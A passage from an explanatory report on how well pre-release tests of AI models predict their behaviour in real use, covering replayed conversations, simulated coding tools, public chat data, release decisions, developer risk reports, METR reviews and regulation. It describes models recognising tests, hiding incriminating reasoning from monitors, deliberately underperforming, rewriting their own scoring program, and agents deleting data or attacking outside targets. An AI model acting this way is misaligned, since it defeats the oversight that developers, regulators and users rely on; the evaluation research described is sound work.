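OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the rates of unwanted behaviour in the replays with those in use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures cover only the error caused by differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. OpenAI had published predicted rates for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but could not fairly check them because it had changed the simulation so much by the next release.

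### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

Replayed conversations come from real use, so a model should have little reason to think it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read whole conversations and judged whether each came from real use or a test. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about being graded or overseen.

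| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The judges labelled almost every standard test as a test, mainly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution". They gave the same label to about one in twenty real conversations and about one in twenty simulated ones, often because a user was trying the model out or asking for help with homework. For this model and this kind of conversation, replaying seems to solve much of the problem that evaluation awareness causes.

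However, the comparison favoured the method because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason for concern. In a simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so Astra may just mention tests more often in any setting. Its rate in real coding work would show whether it does. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in real use and in the simulation.

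### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat, because each step depends on what the previous one did to files, websites and other programs. A developer usually cannot restore all of those to their earlier state, and should not run an untested model on live systems, where it might delete something. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file or send a message, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given.

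They tried this on roughly 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command gets the same response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a collection of real tool responses from other tasks
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

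A language model judged how realistic the simulations were. It saw the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, almost the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks in this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones.

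A better judge might have noticed more differences. The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and in later simulations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won only about 42 percent of the time. The original record also helps least where accuracy matters most, when the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the new agent searches for passwords that the old one ignored, for example, the simulator has no record of what that search would have found.

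Even so, the method has correctly forecast one increase in severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in this way more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring found an increase of similar size when OpenAI's staff used the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff's work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on use of the old model.

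In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the same comparison. Across 54,218 tasks, it counted 34 severe cases for Astra, or about 0.06 percent, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. The card also describes simulations that the UK AI Security Institute ran before the release. When Astra's instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. The two percentages are compatible because the institute built situations that would tempt a model to attack an outsider, while OpenAI sampled ordinary work, in which such situations rarely arise. A company needs OpenAI's figure to estimate how much harm its customers will see this month, and the institute's to know what might happen if a customer gives the model an unusually tempting task.

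### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat any of this directly. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these to each of three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

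Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where the public data fail. Across five models and 19 behaviours, WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in real use, and 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. Errors were far larger for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting. WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, even though they took place before the behaviour was known.

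Outside testers also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, their average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning mattered most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone. The error there roughly tripled.

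Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers. Their ranking of 11 of these models was almost the same as the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Because this compares two tests with each other rather than with real use, it does not extend the main finding to other developers. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know whether the rankings agree because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. An OpenAI model did the grading. Switching to a different grader barely changed the order, but that grader was also from OpenAI.

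All the comparisons with real use in these studies come from one developer, OpenAI, and nearly all from one product. Williams and colleagues ask other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. A result from a second laboratory would be more useful than another from OpenAI, because the users, product software and graders would all be different.

### Harms that a good forecast can miss

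A forecast can match the measured outcome while both are wrong about the amount of harm, because the same grader labels the replies before and after release. If it misses half of all cases each time, the two rates will still agree. OpenAI had checked its graders earlier, but they depend on reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the fall from 73 severe cases to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more cases.

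The sample is also limited to users who let OpenAI train on their conversations, and somebody planning a crime has a reason to refuse. It excludes companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. The coding company's customers are mostly businesses, so the ChatGPT results are weak evidence of how well a forecast would work for them. To find out, the company would have to replay its own customers' sessions, with their permission.

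Like every test of this kind, replaying conversations cannot measure very rare harms. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a million customers each sent ten requests a day, a harm of that frequency would occur 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the results for the oversampling. For example, a company could replay risky conversations 50 times as often as others and count each failure among them as a fiftieth of a failure. This helps only if the company can tell which conversations are risky. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming.

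Replaying old conversations also gives no evidence about requests that people will make for the first time. Customers who have learned that the old assistant cannot manage a database do not ask it to, so none of their conversations show what the new one would do with a database. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large jumps in what a model can do. They also simulated only one reply at a time. Simulating several replies did not improve the estimates in early experiments, but the models in those experiments were used in much the same way as their predecessors. If the coding company's new assistant can work unattended for a day and the old one managed only ten minutes, the old sessions will contain few situations like those the new one reaches in its ninth hour.

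## How much evidence of transfer to demand before release

A forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of 21, may be good enough for releasing one product but not another. Two people who agree on every number in the coding company's files can still disagree about whether it should release its assistant, because they may differ on how bad each possible mistake would be or on who bears the burden of proof.

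### Two ways to be wrong

The company can err by holding back a safe assistant or by releasing an unsafe one. Suppose a needless delay costs $1 million in lost sales and slower work for customers. Suppose also that an unsafe assistant responds harmfully to 1 percent of requests and an acceptable one to 0.5 percent. By Kaur's calculation, 520 answers with no harmful ones among them would then cut the probability that the assistant is unsafe from 50 percent to 7 percent.

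That calculation assumed that the test resembles use. Suppose the company thinks there is still a 10 percent chance that the test is uninformative about use, which would leave the probability at 50 percent. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 11 percent.

Whether 11 percent is low enough depends on the harm. An unsafe assistant might delete files that customers can restore from backups, at a total cost of $5 million, or it might leak bank passwords, at a cost of $200 million.

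| | Deleted files | Leaked passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the assistant is unsafe and the company releases it | $5 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss from releasing (11% of that) | $0.55 million | $22 million |
| Expected loss from holding back (89% of $1 million) | $0.89 million | $0.89 million |
| Better choice | Release | Hold back |

If a needless delay causes a loss of D and releasing an unsafe system causes a loss of H, release is better when the probability that the system is unsafe is below D/(D + H). That limit is about 17 percent when the harm is deleted files and 0.5 percent when it is leaked passwords.

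Testing more prompts would not change the decision about passwords. Even if unlimited clean answers reduced the 7 percent to zero, the doubt about transfer would still leave 5 percent, ten times the limit. The company would have to reduce that doubt to below one in a hundred before any test of this kind could justify release. For deleted files, it could release on the existing 520 answers even if there were a one in five chance that the test has no bearing on use.

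The example allows only two choices, releasing now or not at all, but a company could also reduce the possible loss by releasing in stages. The example also adds everyone's losses together. If the company had to pay only $4 million of the $200 million, its own expected loss from releasing would be $0.44 million. Releasing would then be better for the company even if it bore the whole cost of delay, and its customers would bear most of the risk.

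Holding back a system can weaken its developer's competitive position. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In an account quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months. He argues that it also gave many companies time to secure their systems. He says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block many legitimate biologists, because a filter has to block a lot of harmless work to miss very little.

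The same trade-off arises within a single conversation. In November 2026 Anthropic recommended that developers measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail people who needed to be told where to get help.

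### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is too weak to settle the question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine, but most software goes on sale without anyone's permission, and people who think it is dangerous have to make their case afterwards.

Choosing a starting probability can also be an unstated choice about how much evidence of transfer to demand. The company's calculation began at 50 percent. Someone with the same 520 answers and the same doubt about transfer, who began at 1 percent because earlier assistants had mostly been harmless, would end at about 0.17 percent and release the assistant even when the possible harm was leaked passwords.

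There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It knows the most about the system and profits from the release, while many of the people at risk have not agreed to that risk. If it releases on weak evidence, users may be harmed before anyone knows whether the system is safe.

A strict standard may demand evidence that no test can supply. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can test the most dangerous behaviours under highly realistic conditions, and tests of any practical length provide little evidence about very rare harms. A rule that required proof of transfer in such cases would in effect ban release. That might be the right policy if the harm is grave enough, but its supporters should then defend it as a ban. A regulator that did not intend a ban might end up accepting a test that only looked like proof.

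Developers have moved away from committing to such a rule. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company has some reason to want flexibility if its competitors do not slow down, but outsiders then have more need to check its reasoning. Researchers have proposed three ways to let them check it.

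### Declaring the assumptions

A developer can write down what would have to be true for its test result to support its safety claim. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require this. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, were concerned with tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart identified three assumptions behind that inference, and asked whether anyone could justify them:

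| Assumption | When people misuse the model | When the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant way of causing harm | Possibly, with expert help, though hard against a hostile state | Much harder, because the model may notice ways that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the harmful one | Possibly, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how, because the model may take a route that bypasses the proxy |
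| Testers got the model to show its full ability | Possibly, if testers have more access to the model than attackers | Unclear how, because the model may deliberately underperform |

The third assumption is easier to justify for misuse because testers only have to do better than attackers. For example, they can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets a restricted one. To show that a model could not do harm on its own, testers would have to find the limit of its abilities.

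Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers plan to watch for precursors (lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one) and to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors have to come first, and if the gap is long enough for developers to run a test before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could rigorously justify either assumption. A track record of accurate forecasts would help, but they pointed out that there may not be many generations of models in which to build one.

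Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish the list of assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out details that would help attackers, and independent experts would review it. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They also thought many of the assumptions could not be well justified at the time, so their rule would have halted a lot of work. A regulator could require the declarations without the automatic halt and decide case by case how much doubt to accept.

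The coding company needs a longer list, because it makes a claim about what its assistant tends to do as well as what it can do. It would have to declare that its test prompts and tools resemble its customers' requests and tools, and that the assistant does not behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Developers have started to set out their reasoning in a similar form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, which is close to the first assumption in the table. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. Its models might be better at acting in secret than it believes, dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models, and models might recognise tests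 more often than it thinks.

Some assumptions are so ordinary that nobody thinks to state them, such as the assumption that a safeguard is switched on. Anthropic uses filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. Even a perfect laboratory result for the filters would have been no evidence about those 133 million conversations. Unlike most of the assumptions in the table, this one was easy to check.

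### Scoring a developer's predictions

A developer can list its assumptions and still not understand its model. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests testing that understanding directly by asking the developer to predict results it has not seen. A regulator deciding whether to license a model might proceed as follows:

1. The developer submits the model and its own test results.
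2. The regulator builds a second set of tests, with the same kind of task but a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer's staff receive a detailed description of the new tests, in a monitored place where they cannot run them.
4. For each test, they predict whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release or refuse permission. The regulator would need a fairly large set of tests to tell whether the developer had done better than chance. Someone guessing on 50 yes-or-no questions will get 30 or more right about one time in ten, so a score of 60 percent would be weak evidence of doing better than chance. With 100 questions, a guesser would get 60 or more right about one time in 35.

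Fifty percent accuracy can also be the wrong baseline for judging a developer's predictions. If the model succeeds at 90 percent of the tests, a developer that always predicts success will be right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about individual tasks. Chan suggests comparing the developer with independent experts who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

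Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise it more. But if a developer loses ten points for a missed danger and one for a false alarm, it should predict danger whenever it thinks the chance is above one in eleven. Its predictions would then be cautious, but the regulator would learn little from them about what the developer understood. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate. Another option is for the regulator to ask for probabilities and score them by a rule that rewards honest ones. It could then give missed dangers more weight when it decides on release, rather than in the scoring.

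Chan's more basic objection is that the regulator could skip the predictions and run more tests. If the model does well on all of them, it might not matter that some results surprised its developer. That seems right for situations the regulator can test. Predictions are more useful for the many situations it can't test, because if new tests have repeatedly surprised a developer, users probably will too. But success in predicting a second set of tests may not carry over to predicting use. OpenAI's published forecasts faced a harder test in this respect, because OpenAI scored them against real conversations.

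### Grading studies for external validity

Regulators also rely on published research, most of which they did not commission and cannot repeat. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies related to the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI systems. The studies cover eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to this, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves to other computers. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its findings would hold elsewhere. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

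On the last point, external validity, they asked:

- Did the study use a narrow or unrepresentative set of models, tasks or conditions?
- Did the setting differ in important ways from real use?
- Did the researchers use suitable methods to bring out the ability in question?
- Could their own choices, such as the wording of prompts, have produced the result?
- Could the model's awareness of being tested have affected it, and did anyone check?

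Each answer contributed to a grade of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 grades for external validity. None was "reasonable", 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". The studies received better grades for measuring the right thing, including seven of "reasonable".

A study can get a middling grade because it supports one conclusion better than another. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then went further than anything in their training and rewrote the program that scored them. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, but further training to discourage it did not eliminate it. The finding is good evidence that such behaviour can develop, but much weaker evidence about how often it would develop in a model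 not trained on that unusual series of tasks.

Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated a system's ability to copy itself "speculative", because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. They do not think weak evidence justifies inaction by regulators, since the harm could be irreversible and better studies are possible. They also advise against holding every risk to the same standard of evidence, because a risk with a complicated chain of causes will look less well established than an equally serious risk with a simple one.

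A regulator using their scheme to decide on releases should set a higher minimum for external validity. A single "insufficient" makes a study "speculative", but a study receives the strongest rating if two of its three grades are "reasonable" and the third is "proceed with caution". The only study to receive that rating was the one by Phuong and colleagues that counted against situational awareness, and its weaker grade was for external validity. This rule makes sense for judging how good a study is, but in a decision about use, good marks for measurement cannot make up for doubt about whether the result transfers.

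The grades are also matters of judgement. The researchers chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results, and they had no independent standard to check their rules against. The graders could also see language models' comments on each study, so their judgements were not fully independent. Still, one harsh grader is unlikely to explain why no study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity, because each grade needed a majority.

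### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

In its August report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's whole argument that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

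Limited capability can be a better reason for reassurance than good behavior, which may depend on who is using the model, what tools it has and whether it thinks somebody is watching. A model that cannot carry out a complicated attack is harmless in that respect in most settings. But this reassurance lasts only until somebody builds a more capable model, and it assumes that the tests found the model's real limits. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself warned that a model could deliberately underperform in a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

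Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted this safeguard too much.

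METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that only became available after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

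In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Outside reviewers may have to choose between seeing the evidence and being able to show it to others. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which redactions mattered. That is much better than a developer's unsupported word, but readers have to trust METR's judgement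 of evidence they cannot see.

### What governments and official reports ask for

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use or what risks it will pose. It also describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

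The European Union's AI Act partly addresses the gap between tests and use by requiring evidence from use. Providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents. They may also test many of these systems in real conditions before selling them. Such a test normally needs an authority's approval and the participants' informed consent. It can last up to six months, with one extension of the same length, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

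The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and an accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

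The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, after the deadline for hiring auditors. The standards will need to specify whether a company passes if an auditor finds, as METR did in October, that a conclusion is probably right but rests on inadequate evidence.
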